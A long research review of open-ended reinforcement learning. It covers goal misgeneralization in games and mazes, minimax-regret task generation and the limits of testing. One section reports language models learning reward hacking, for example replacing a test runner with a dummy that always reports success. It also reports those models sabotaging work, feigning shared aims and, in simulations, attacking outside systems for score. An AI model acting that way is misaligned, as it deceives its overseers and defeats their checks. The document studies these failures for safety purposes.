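The evidence is strongest for predicting average skill. If several runs of the same process have reached a similar level, the next will probably reach it too, as long as the conditions and run length stay about the same. This prediction can fail. In Lenski's long-term evolution experiment, one population of E. coli evolved the ability to eat citrate, a food supply it had not been using, and the population's size jumped. An agent's average score could similarly rise suddenly if it learned a skill that unlocked many tasks at once.

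For particular skills, the evidence supports estimates of probability more than firm predictions. Repeated runs can show how often a skill appears, which was about half the time for the test for equal numbers in Avida, and forking can show when its chances change. Both methods work only for skills that somebody thinks to measure. There is also reason to expect open-ended training to be less repeatable than the bacterial experiments. Blount and colleagues note that complex environments and organisms that change their own surroundings create more opportunities to diverge, and in POET the agents' abilities help determine which environments survive.

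There is little evidence that anyone can predict when a skill will appear. The citrate case happened once, so we can infer almost nothing from it about how long another population would take, and even experienced researchers badly misjudged timing in the digital experiments.

Replays can only show how likely something was in a stretch of training that has already happened. This limit matters especially for open-ended training, because an open-ended run eventually goes further than any earlier run, and under the novelty condition of Hughes and colleagues there is always something harder to predict ahead. Developers could partly get around this by running isolated copies of the system ahead of the main run and checking what they learn. If a dangerous skill had a 7% chance of appearing in each copy during the next stretch, 5 copies would have about a 30% chance of revealing it and 20 copies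 about a 77% chance. Even if no copy revealed the skill, it could still appear in the main run.

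## Whether agents trained on varied tasks learn the intended goal

Developers who can predict which skills an open-ended run will produce may still not know what the agent will use them for. Suppose an agent has practiced on thousands of obstacle courses, each with a coin at the far end. It may have learned to get the coin or just to reach the end, and its training scores would be the same either way. If someone moves the coin, the agent may run past it while still avoiding every obstacle. Safety researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

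Reaching the end of the course is a proxy goal, meaning that it leads to nearly the same behavior as the intended goal in training but different behavior elsewhere. A course with the coin halfway along is a distinguishing level, because an agent that pursues the proxy goal there does poorly at the intended goal of getting the coin.

Goal misgeneralization differs from incompetence, such as when an agent falls into a pit because it hasn't seen one before. It also differs from the effects of a badly written reward. A vacuum cleaner that punctures its own bag earns a high reward because its reward function is flawed. An agent that runs past the coin it was trained to collect earns nothing for doing so, and its reward function is correct.

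### Games with one feature changed

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first posted in 2021). They used Procgen, a set of simple video games with program-generated levels. The agents saw only the pixels and normally trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In each of four experiments, the researchers changed one feature of the levels between training and testing.

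| Game | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random place | Generally ignored the coin and went to the end |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | The goal is a yellow diagonal line | The maze contains a red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time (102 trials) |
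| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest |

The 89% excludes trials in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. In the last game, the agent needs a key to open each chest and earns reward only for opening chests. When chests are plentiful, an agent that simply collects keys will do well. In the test, the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

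Langosco and colleagues then trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomizing the coin in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. If these runs used the standard 100,000 levels, 2% would be about 2,000 levels. The experiment doesn't show that 2% is enough in general, or that it fully solved the problem even in CoinRun.

The results from the maze with cheese were less encouraging. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though heading for the corner no longer led it straight to the cheese.

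Researchers designed Procgen levels to vary widely in layout and obstacles so that agents would learn general skills. The agents still learned the wrong goal, because the one feature that would have distinguished it from the intended goal never varied. Langosco and colleagues list a varied training environment as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, because an agent that trains on too few levels tends to memorize sequences of actions and fail on new levels. Their other precondition is a proxy goal that matches the intended one in training. Open-ended training is designed to supply the first condition, and whether it removes the second depends on which features the task generator changes.

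### Following the wrong partner

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) added examples from a wider range of systems. They designed most of these to show the failure, but found one in an agent that other DeepMind researchers had built for a different purpose.

One agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world and has to visit colored spheres in an order it doesn't know at the start. It earns reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, it was often accompanied by a scripted bot that visited the spheres in the right order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the order. It was never rewarded for following, although it was separately trained to predict the bot's position.

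Shah and colleagues replaced the bot with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it anyway, steering skillfully around obstacles while its reward became increasingly negative. An agent that moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The agent could see its past reward, so it had the information to notice the mistake. When Shah and colleagues instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was ordinary incompetence and did much less harm.

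Of the other examples, the one most relevant to open-ended training has no separate test phase. An agent on a 10-by-10 grid gets a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down, and it learns continuously in a world that never resets. Trees grow back faster when more remain. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29% with nine trees standing, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. The best long-term policy is therefore to chop slowly when trees are scarce.

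Early in training, the agent was so bad at chopping that any improvement increased its reward, so the reward did not distinguish between chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible. The agent then became skilled enough to cut down nearly every tree, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. With the minimum regrowth rate set to zero, it destroyed all the trees and could never recover. By getting better at its task, the agent itself created the situation in which the two goals led to different rewards, and agents in an open-ended run could do the same.

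It is debatable whether the tree example is goal misgeneralization or incompetence. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent to be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra training would make it perform well. The agent was able to chop at different speeds, but it may not yet have learned that trees grow back more slowly when there are fewer of them.

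Shah and colleagues also show how easily designers can overlook a feature that never varies. In another of their games, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. When it trained on 25-step episodes, monsters were almost always around. In 200-step tests, it destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. XLand's games vary enormously, but its episode length is also fixed, at 900 steps.

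The researchers also repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. A narrow range of variation was enough in CoinRun but not in the maze with cheese. Nobody can yet predict how much variation is needed to keep an agent from learning a given proxy goal, and the researchers accept that examples designed to show a failure are weak evidence of how common it is.

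### Luck, order and labels

To study why an agent learns one goal instead of another, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the maze with the yellow line in a simpler form and trained more than 1,000 agents. Langosco and colleagues had described the agent as preferring color to shape, but because yellow is a mixture of red and green, an agent can find a yellow line by looking at only one of the image's red, green and blue channels.

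When Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave 100 agents a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, many chose the line and others the gem. The agents' training had differed only in the random seed. The researchers think the agents that had learned to detect green went to the green line, while those that had learned to detect red couldn't see the line and went to the gem. The difference came from an arbitrary choice during training, but an observer might have concluded that some agents cared about shape and others about color. In another experiment, one agent out of 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

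Agents with the same score can differ in their goals as well as their skills, and a developer who trains only one agent cannot tell whether it is unusual.

The order of training also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek objects of particular shapes and colors in small mazes. Twelve agents had one goal throughout, and the other 96 had one goal for 3 million steps and then another for 3 million more. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with colors and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

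In Brown and Young's two-stage experiments, agents kept some attraction to their first goal after training on the second, even when the two goals had nothing in common. When both goals had the same shape, the agent became more attracted to that shape and learned to care less about the new color. Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably. In open-ended training, an agent's goal may change thousands of times, and the generator chooses the order. Brown and Young found that a simple model could predict the preferences well from the training history, which is encouraging. However, they tested it on only two stages, and nobody has shown that it works for long runs.

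*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to show that more training on one set of tasks can ruin performance on another. The researchers first trained a small model to imitate a mixture of two characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. The model played each about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to questions labeled A.

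Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero. The drop occurred because the model had learned to act as Alice, who refuses B questions, not because it had lost the ability to answer them. In another version, where the labels were years, training on 2025 tasks left the model doing badly on 2026 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks left it doing badly on 2027 ones. A developer who hopes to fix each new problem through continual training might see steady progress while the model still fails on whatever comes next. But the researchers built this tendency in and say it may not resemble natural failures closely, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but not that it is likely.

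### Whether behavior shows that an agent has a goal

One objection is that none of these agents wants anything. The CoinRun agent may have learned a habit of pressing "right", and calling this a goal might add nothing. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes the same complaint about research on language models. It argues that many studies of AI "scheming" attribute beliefs and goals to models without findings that justify it, and that a model which can play many roles has no single identity to hold those goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes a related point. We can usually infer an animal's beliefs from its behavior because we have a fair idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model we are unsure about both its beliefs and its aims, so many combinations can explain the same action.

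An experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives the objection some support. Their agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward to help train the actor. The critic gave high estimates near the wall at the end of a CoinRun level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes where it reached the wall. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there. The actor and the critic had apparently learned different proxy goals, neither of which was the coin, so it is hard to say which was the agent's real goal.

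Shah and colleagues define goals without reference to desires: an agent's behavior is consistent with a goal if it can be seen as performing the corresponding task well. This definition is enough to describe an agent that pursues an unintended goal, but it is so broad that even a rock's behavior is consistent with the goal of staying where it is. They exclude such cases by requiring that the task be nontrivial and that the agent keep its abilities in the new situation.

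Langosco and colleagues propose a statistical test that compares two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent was heading for some goal, or it was a "device" following a fixed rule about what to do when it sees a wall or an empty square. If the path is more probable under the first explanation, the test classifies it as goal-directed. On a 20-by-20 grid, paths that went efficiently to the wrong place had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, while paths that wandered at random had a probability of about 7%. But the researchers had scripted these paths to imitate each kind of failure. They accept that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it is hard to decide beforehand which goals to consider.

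*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) offers a philosophical reply based on Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. If treating a system as an agent with beliefs and desires helps us explain what it does, that is at least good evidence that it is one. Brown and Young's results fit this reply. They used three quarters of the pairs to score how much a particular agent seemed to value each object, then predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. They were right 89.73% of the time, against 50% expected from guessing. Nothing in training had required the agents to have consistent preferences about unfamiliar objects.

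Describing an agent as having a habit or a goal works equally well for predicting that it will run past the coin in the next level, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about what happens when the agent becomes more capable. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes agents with internally represented goals, which choose actions by predicting whether those actions will lead to outcomes they favor. If such an agent favors the wrong outcomes, improving its predictions would make its behavior worse, because it would pursue those outcomes more competently. Better predictions would not have this effect on an agent that only has a habit of going right.

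An agent's behavior doesn't always show whether it learned the intended goal, especially if the agent is capable and behaves well only because doing so serves some other goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore examines models' internal representations as well as their actions.

### Wrong goals when nobody chose the goal

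The standard definition of goal misgeneralization assumes that designers intended a particular reward. This assumption holds for POET, whose walkers are all supposed to move forward. It also holds for XLand if we take the intended goal to be the one given in the agent's observation. The XLand agent's habit of tagging players who hold relevant objects would count as goal misgeneralization if it made the agent do badly in new games that it was capable of playing well.

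The definition no longer applies if the task generator invents the rewards, as Clune proposed. Each level still has a reward, but nobody specifically intended it, so an agent that scores poorly on it hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. The agent may also have learned something dangerous even if it scores well on every reward.

In an invented example, a generator produces 10,000 levels in which two players gather, build or race, with a different reward each time. The second player is always a simple program, and pushing it aside never reduces the agent's reward. The agent learns to clear other players out of its path and earns the maximum reward on every level. Its developers plan to use it in a warehouse with human workers. They would say it had learned the wrong goal, but none of the generated rewards conflicts with what it learned.

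Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish between the ideal objective, explicit incentives and agent incentives. In directed training, goal misgeneralization is a gap between the explicit incentives and the agent incentives. If a generator writes the rewards, the explicit incentives no longer express what the designer wants, so it makes more sense to compare the agent incentives directly with the ideal objective. On this reading, an agent has the wrong goal if it competently pursues something that conflicts with what the designers want from the whole process, including safety, even if it scores well on the generated tasks.

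A drawback of this reading is that designers can't treat every unexpected goal as a fault, because the ideal objective of an open-ended search is vague and they may hope for agents with aims they hadn't thought of. They could instead list some outcomes that would be unacceptable on any task, such as injuring a bystander, and build levels in which a suspected habit would lead to one. In the warehouse example, they might put a fragile bystander in the agent's way. These would serve as distinguishing levels even though nobody had chosen a goal for each of the original tasks, but they would reveal only the habits that somebody suspected.

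A generator might also find, on its own, levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that generators searching for high-regret levels are better than domain randomization at keeping agents from learning proxy goals. But regret depends on the reward, so this method needs a reward that somebody intended.

### Reward hacking in large language models

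Developers now train large language models by reinforcement learning on many tasks that are scored automatically by programs called graders. Models sometimes learn to get high scores by cheating the grader, which is called reward hacking. Researchers have been asking whether a model that learns to cheat also learns to misbehave in other ways.

In a study published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on artificial documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that the company actually used. Yudelson and Ivanov summarize this design in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. The model learned to cheat, and it also misbehaved consistently in evaluations of other conduct, sabotaging work, cooperating with malicious people and pretending to share its developers' aims.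 Three remedies helped: preventing the cheating, giving the model more varied safety training, and telling it during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable.

Other teams have had trouble reproducing the wider misbehavior. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute used openly available models and saw cheating consistently but other misbehavior only sometimes, with peak rates of roughly 4% to 12%. Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks without first teaching them how to cheat. Both learned to cheat anyway. One trick was to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. After training, both models scored about zero on the six kinds of misbehavior that MacDiarmid and colleagues had measured, except for one kind that Kimi K2.5 had already shown before training.

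One of Yudelson and Ivanov's possible explanations is relevant to open-ended training. A model that learns a few tricks that always work may come to act as a cheater in general, while a model that needs many different tricks may learn only the tricks. If so, varied tasks would limit the damage. They warn that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results, that their tasks were probably no more varied than Anthropic's, and that they may simply have trained too little.

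In a follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew could be cheated. In evaluations with a clear grader, the resulting model would do serious harm for a high score, including, in simulations, attacking outside computer systems. The model they started from never made such attacks. Without a clear grader, or any way to score highly by misbehaving, the trained model appeared aligned. This suggests that it had learned to pursue the score itself.

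Reward hacking differs from running past the coin because the graders did reward cheating. The fault was in the explicit incentives, which the model followed closely. The next step, in which a tendency learned on some tasks appears on very different ones, does resemble goal misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two failures can also occur together, and that reward tampering can itself be a kind of goal misgeneralization. For example, an agent trained only on correct rewards might learn to increase its score, which would look the same as doing the task until the agent found a way to change the score directly.

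A task generator that writes its own graders could produce many that reward cheating. If 1% of a million generated tasks rewarded cheating, the agent could practice it on 10,000 tasks whose graders nobody had read. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary behavioral tests gave little sign of a problem with their model. In its assessment of real cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic similarly reported that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment as severe as the incidents showed.

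## Whether task generators that hunt for failures correct the wrong goal

The agent that runs past the coin has high regret on any level where the coin isn't at the end. A generator that searches for high-regret levels should therefore find the levels that expose the proxy goal and train the agent on them, even if nobody has guessed what that goal is. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved that this works under idealized conditions and then tested it in three small mazes.

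### Average return and worst-case regret

Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π on level θ under the intended goal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The regret is G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), where the maximum is over all policies π′. For a distribution Λ of levels, V(π; Λ) and G(π; Λ) are the averages over that distribution.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the intended goal. The constant C sets how badly an agent has to do before its behavior counts as a failure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues did not formally define low reward in their definition of goal misgeneralization.

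A share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, and so is a larger share β of the levels the agent meets after deployment. The other levels in both groups are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two training aims. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so they accept any policy within a tolerance ε of the best.

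- *Maximum expected value* is the usual aim, and the one that domain randomization pursues. The agent should have a high average return on a fixed training distribution: V(π; Λ_train) ≥ max V(π′; Λ_train) − ε.
- *Minimax expected regret* uses an adversary that may choose any distribution of levels. The agent should have low regret even on the distribution that makes its regret highest. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the condition is simply that G(π; Λ) ≤ ε for every Λ.

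By their first theorem, if α ≤ ε, at least one policy satisfies the maximum expected value aim, pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment, and falls more than βC short of the best return there. The proof constructs a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance ε. After deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

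They prove in their second theorem that every policy that satisfies the minimax aim comes within ε of the best return after deployment, whatever mixture of levels it meets there, because the adversary could have chosen that mixture.

In this invented example, α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.9. A perfect agent earns 1 on every level. A proxy-seeking agent earns 1 on non-distinguishing levels and 0.05 on distinguishing ones.

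| Levels | Perfect agent | Proxy-seeking agent | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training mixture, 1% distinguishing | 1 | 0.9905 | 0.0095 |
| The adversary's choice, all distinguishing | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Deployment, all distinguishing | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The proxy-seeking agent satisfies the maximum expected value aim, because its training shortfall of 0.0095 is below 0.02. It falls far short of the minimax aim, which would require it to earn at least 0.98 after deployment.

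The first theorem shows that a bad policy can pass, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to find one. Even a tolerance below α isn't necessarily safe. If ε were 0.005, the agent in the table would fail, but an agent that pursued the proxy goal on half of the distinguishing levels would pass with a training shortfall of 0.00475. Its shortfall after deployment would be 0.475.

The guarantee also depends on the scale of the rewards. If injuring a bystander lowered an agent's return by 0.01, an agent that injured one on every level could still be within a tolerance of 0.02.

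### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments in which a mouse moves around a randomly generated maze on a 15-by-15 grid, including the border walls. They based these on the games in which Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated the problem.

| Environment | Reward | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 1 for reaching the cheese | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner |
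| Cheese on a Dish | 1 for reaching the cheese | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | Reach the dish |
| Keys and Chests | 1 for each chest opened, which uses up a key | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys for their own sake |

They varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels. Agents trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests.

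The team compared domain randomization with two methods that select levels by regret. One of these, robust prioritised level replay, uses an archive much like AdA's. It ranks the archive's 4,096 levels by the agent's regret and draws new candidates from the training distribution.

ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) does the same and also edits copies of the levels it has just trained on. In the main experiments, it made 12 small edits to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. None of these edits could turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, but ACCEL could fill its archive with variations on any distinguishing level it came across.

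Both methods require the best achievable return on a level. The team tried estimating it with the highest return the agent had ever earned on that level, which developers could do in almost any environment. They also tried calculating it exactly, which was possible because the mazes were small. For Keys and Chests, this meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for each level.

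### What the agents learned

Domain randomization produced agents that pursued the proxy goal unless distinguishing levels were fairly common. The regret-based methods usually coped with much smaller shares.

| Training method | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Fails until α is about 10% | Works from about 1% | Fails until α is about 10% |
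| Level selection with estimated regret | Works at 1% | Works at some shares where randomization fails | ACCEL does worse than randomization |
| ACCEL with exact regret | Works at every positive α tested | Works at every positive α tested | Works at every positive α tested |

The agents that failed were still competent. They did well on non-distinguishing levels, and on distinguishing levels they went efficiently to the corner or the dish.

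The training settings show roughly how much level selection matters. With 256 levels per round, domain randomization would have gone through about 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps. At α = 1%, roughly 16,000 of those were distinguishing, and the agent in Cheese in the Corner still learned to go to the corner. ACCEL would have drawn a similar number of new levels. At the smallest α, only about 16 of them were distinguishing, but with exact regret scores this was enough for ACCEL to find and copy them and train the agent to go to the cheese.

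Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that, with one exception, the generator chose distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the training distribution. It chose them less often as α fell, and with every method that had to estimate regret, the agent learned the proxy goal once α was low enough. Replay with estimated regret was the least robust combination.

The exception was Keys and Chests with estimated regret. Distinguishing levels have only three chests, so an agent rarely gets a high return by luck, and the highest return it has earned so far is a poor estimate of the highest possible return. The generator therefore underestimated the regret of these levels and did not favor them. ACCEL did even worse than replay, apparently because it can also make copies of levels, which increased the effect of the bad estimates.

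Training for longer was a poor substitute for choosing levels well. In Cheese on a Dish with α = 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped producing proxy-seeking agents as training continued past 200 million steps. At lower values of α, it was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million. The regret-based runs took about twice as long per training step because they also had to score levels.

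The team also tried an adversary that looked for levels with low returns instead of high regret. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse could not reach the cheese in typically about 80% of the levels in this adversary's archive, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The agents did badly everywhere, including on ordinary levels.

The experimental setup favors the method because the researchers knew the proxy goals and built environments around them. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's observation had six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which encouraged it to follow the dish. With only one copy of each, all the methods, including domain randomization, were somewhat robust even at small α. The regret-based methods' results changed little as the number of copies increased, so these methods seem most useful when the agent's design or observations make the proxy goal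 easier to learn.

When the team moved the cheese to each possible position in one maze, even some agents that usually found it failed at particular positions. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication in a larger environment, and later work has focused on estimating regret more accurately.

### The reward has to be right in rare levels

The guarantee assumes that the reward still favors the intended goal on distinguishing levels. It does in the mazes, because cheese is worth 1 wherever it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may get the reward wrong on such unusual levels.

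If the graders are flawed, searching for high regret could make reward hacking worse. Suppose a generator can choose between two programming tasks. The first has a sound grader, on which the agent scores 0.7 and the best possible score is 0.8. The second has a faulty grader, on which the agent's honest solution scores 0.6 and a trick that fools the grader scores 1. Measured by the graders, the agent's regret is 0.1 on the first task and 0.4 on the second, so the generator will select the second until the agent learns the trick and its regret falls to zero. Regret-based selection pushes the agent towards whatever the reward favors, so with flawed graders it would favor tasks that teach reward hacking.

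*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a related problem that arises even if every reward in training is correct. An agent that gets its reward from a fallible evaluator may learn to predict what the evaluator will approve instead of to be honest. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, both kinds of agent earn the same reward on every level, so regret can't be used to tell them apart. If the generator found a level on which the evaluator was wrong, the honest agent would be the one with high regret.

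### The levels that reveal the difference have to be available

The adversary in the second theorem can choose only from a given set of levels. If the cheese is in the corner in all of them, an agent that goes to the corner has no regret. With α = 0, neither regret-based method in the main experiments could correct the proxy goal, because no distinguishing level appeared and the permitted edits could not create one.

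When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese anywhere, or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL found distinguishing levels and corrected the agent even with α = 0, including when it used estimated regret. The researchers did not have to specify the proxy goal, but they had to let the generator vary the right feature.

A designer can easily leave out such a feature by accident. For example, XLand's fixed episode length would hide any proxy goal that causes trouble only in longer episodes.

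The agent also has to be able to tell which level it is on. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two doors, the agent gets only one try, and nothing shows which door is right. It can only guess, so its average regret is 0.5. Minimax training then doesn't push the agent to reduce regret below 0.5 on any other level. An agent that earned 0.5 on levels where it could see the cheese and earn 1 would still count as optimal. If the agent met only visible levels after deployment, the guaranteed limit on its shortfall would grow from 0.02 to 0.52.

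According to *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, once the agent reaches the lowest achievable regret bound on every level, the adversary keeps choosing levels where no improvement is possible, and learning stagnates even though the agent could improve on other levels. The paper proposes a refined objective to address this, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues think a similar refinement would restore their guarantee.

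### Regret has to be measurable

Generators usually have to estimate regret from the agent's own attempts. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues compared several such estimates and proposed a new one, maximised negative advantage, in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). All of these estimates give little or no priority to a level that the agent has never solved.

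| Estimate | How it scores a level | Score if the agent has never succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum Monte Carlo | The highest return so far, minus the return the agent predicts | Zero or less |
| Positive value loss | How much better than predicted the attempt went, ignoring disappointments | Usually low |
| Learnability | p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate | Zero |
| Maximised negative advantage | How far the attempt fell short of the best outcome the agent predicted along the way | Zero, by rule |

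A level deserves a low score if nobody can solve it, but it also gets one if the agent runs to the corner every time and never touches the cheese. The estimate used in the maze experiments has the same weakness, and AdA's no-op filter had a similar one. In those experiments, if the agent has earned 0 on every attempt, its highest and latest returns are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret may be close to 1. Once the agent reaches the cheese by accident, the estimate becomes accurate enough for the generator to keep the level. These methods can therefore correct a wrong goal if the agent occasionally does the right thing by chance, and they are weakest when it pursues the proxy goal most reliably.

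The new estimate might detect a proxy goal in a different way. Suppose an agent expects a return of 0.8 as it approaches the corner, then gets nothing because the cheese is elsewhere. Positive value loss does not count this shortfall, while maximised negative advantage would score the level at about 0.8. However, the estimate might favor impossible levels, because the agent's predictions can be too optimistic. Mead and colleagues prevent this by setting the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, but the level in this example would then score zero too.

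Mead and colleagues tested whether agents could solve hand-designed mazes, but did not test for proxy goals. In some mazes, the agent had to find a key to unlock a door. Like distinguishing levels, these were a small fraction of the levels a random generator produced. Prioritised level replay did extremely poorly with either of the two older regret estimates, and much better with the new one. As the training mazes grew from 13 by 13 to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, performance dropped for all the methods tested at those sizes, including replay and ACCEL. A generator that learned to build each maze while the agent explored it did substantially better in the larger mazes, but training took about four times as long.

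Another option is to estimate the best return using a different agent, as Dennis and colleagues did with their antagonist. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the antagonist may get no useful learning signal, which makes the estimate poor. The antagonist could also share the first agent's mistake. If both agents run to the corner, the difference between their returns is zero.

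The same paper describes a method that trains a new policy on every level it evaluates. This gives a better estimate but requires so much computation that developers must choose between accurate scores and checking many levels. *TRACED* (2025) describes a method that needs less computation, which adds a term to positive value loss for the agent's errors in predicting how its environment will change. It proves that a suitable weight on this term tightens the limit on the estimate's worst-case error.

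### What an endless supply of tasks changes

Open-ended training should make it more likely that some levels expose the proxy goal. A generator that writes new environments as program code can vary features that no designer thought to include, such as the length of an episode. But a wider range of levels also makes any particular kind harder to find. If one level in a billion exposes the proxy goal and the generator samples 3 million levels at random, it has about a 0.3% chance of finding any.

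The guarantee weakens when the generator misses levels where the agent has high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if the generator's choice always comes within η of the highest possible regret, the agent comes within ε + η of the best return after deployment. Suppose a proxy-seeking agent has a regret of 0.95 on levels the generator never finds and 0.01 on the worst levels it does find. Then η is at least 0.94. If ε is 0.02, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, only that the agent's return will be within 0.96 of the best.

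The set of levels also keeps changing. An agent might meet the minimax aim on every course POET could generate today and still fail on the first course with a new kind of obstacle. Its developers would have to keep training it as the generator's range expanded, and the guarantee would always apply only to the earlier range.

The other two requirements are harder to meet. Exact regret could be calculated in the mazes because a standard algorithm could solve them, but no such algorithm exists for arbitrary tasks that a language model invents. If the generator also writes the rewards, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will score well on those rewards, and the warehouse agent did that too.

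The point in training at which distinguishing levels appear may also matter. Brown and Young use a model to explain why early goals persist. In it, training on a new goal increases the agent's attraction to that goal until it is strong enough, but does not specifically reduce its attraction to the old one. The model describes training where only the new goal is present. A distinguishing level is more demanding, because the agent can see both the cheese and the dish and loses its reward if it chooses the dish. Late correction may therefore work better with distinguishing levels than with ordinary retraining, but the maze experiments included these levels from the start and did not test this.

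Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect their approach to improve as AI does, because a more capable generator will be better at finding or creating the rare levels that expose a wrong goal. This is an advantage over safety methods that depend on people thinking of every test. But a more capable generator would also be better at finding tasks with faulty graders, and a more capable agent would be better at exploiting them. The approach is therefore most promising where developers can check the reward independently, as they can in a maze or a mathematical proof, and least promising where the generator makes up both the task and the definition of success.

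## Whether testing can keep pace with an endless stream of tasks

Developers who can't be sure that training has given an agent the right goal can still test the agent before they use it. But a test result applies only to one checkpoint and one distribution of tasks, the mixture from which the testers drew their sample. In directed training, developers can usually hold both steady by finishing the training, freezing the agent and testing it on the kind of work it will do, but in an open-ended run the agent and the tasks both keep changing.

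The XLand agent's behavior changed between checkpoints even where its scores did not. Stooke and colleagues took 13 checkpoints from the last generation of training and played each one against all the others, in 1,000 worlds per pairing. In one game, an agent could avoid a clash by choosing the sphere that its opponent didn't need. Later checkpoints did this more often, although it didn't generally earn them more reward. In a version of Chicken, where each player can cooperate or try to dominate, later checkpoints cooperated more with copies of themselves but tended to dominate very early checkpoints. Testing a late checkpoint only against its own copy would have given a misleading picture of how it treats a weaker partner.

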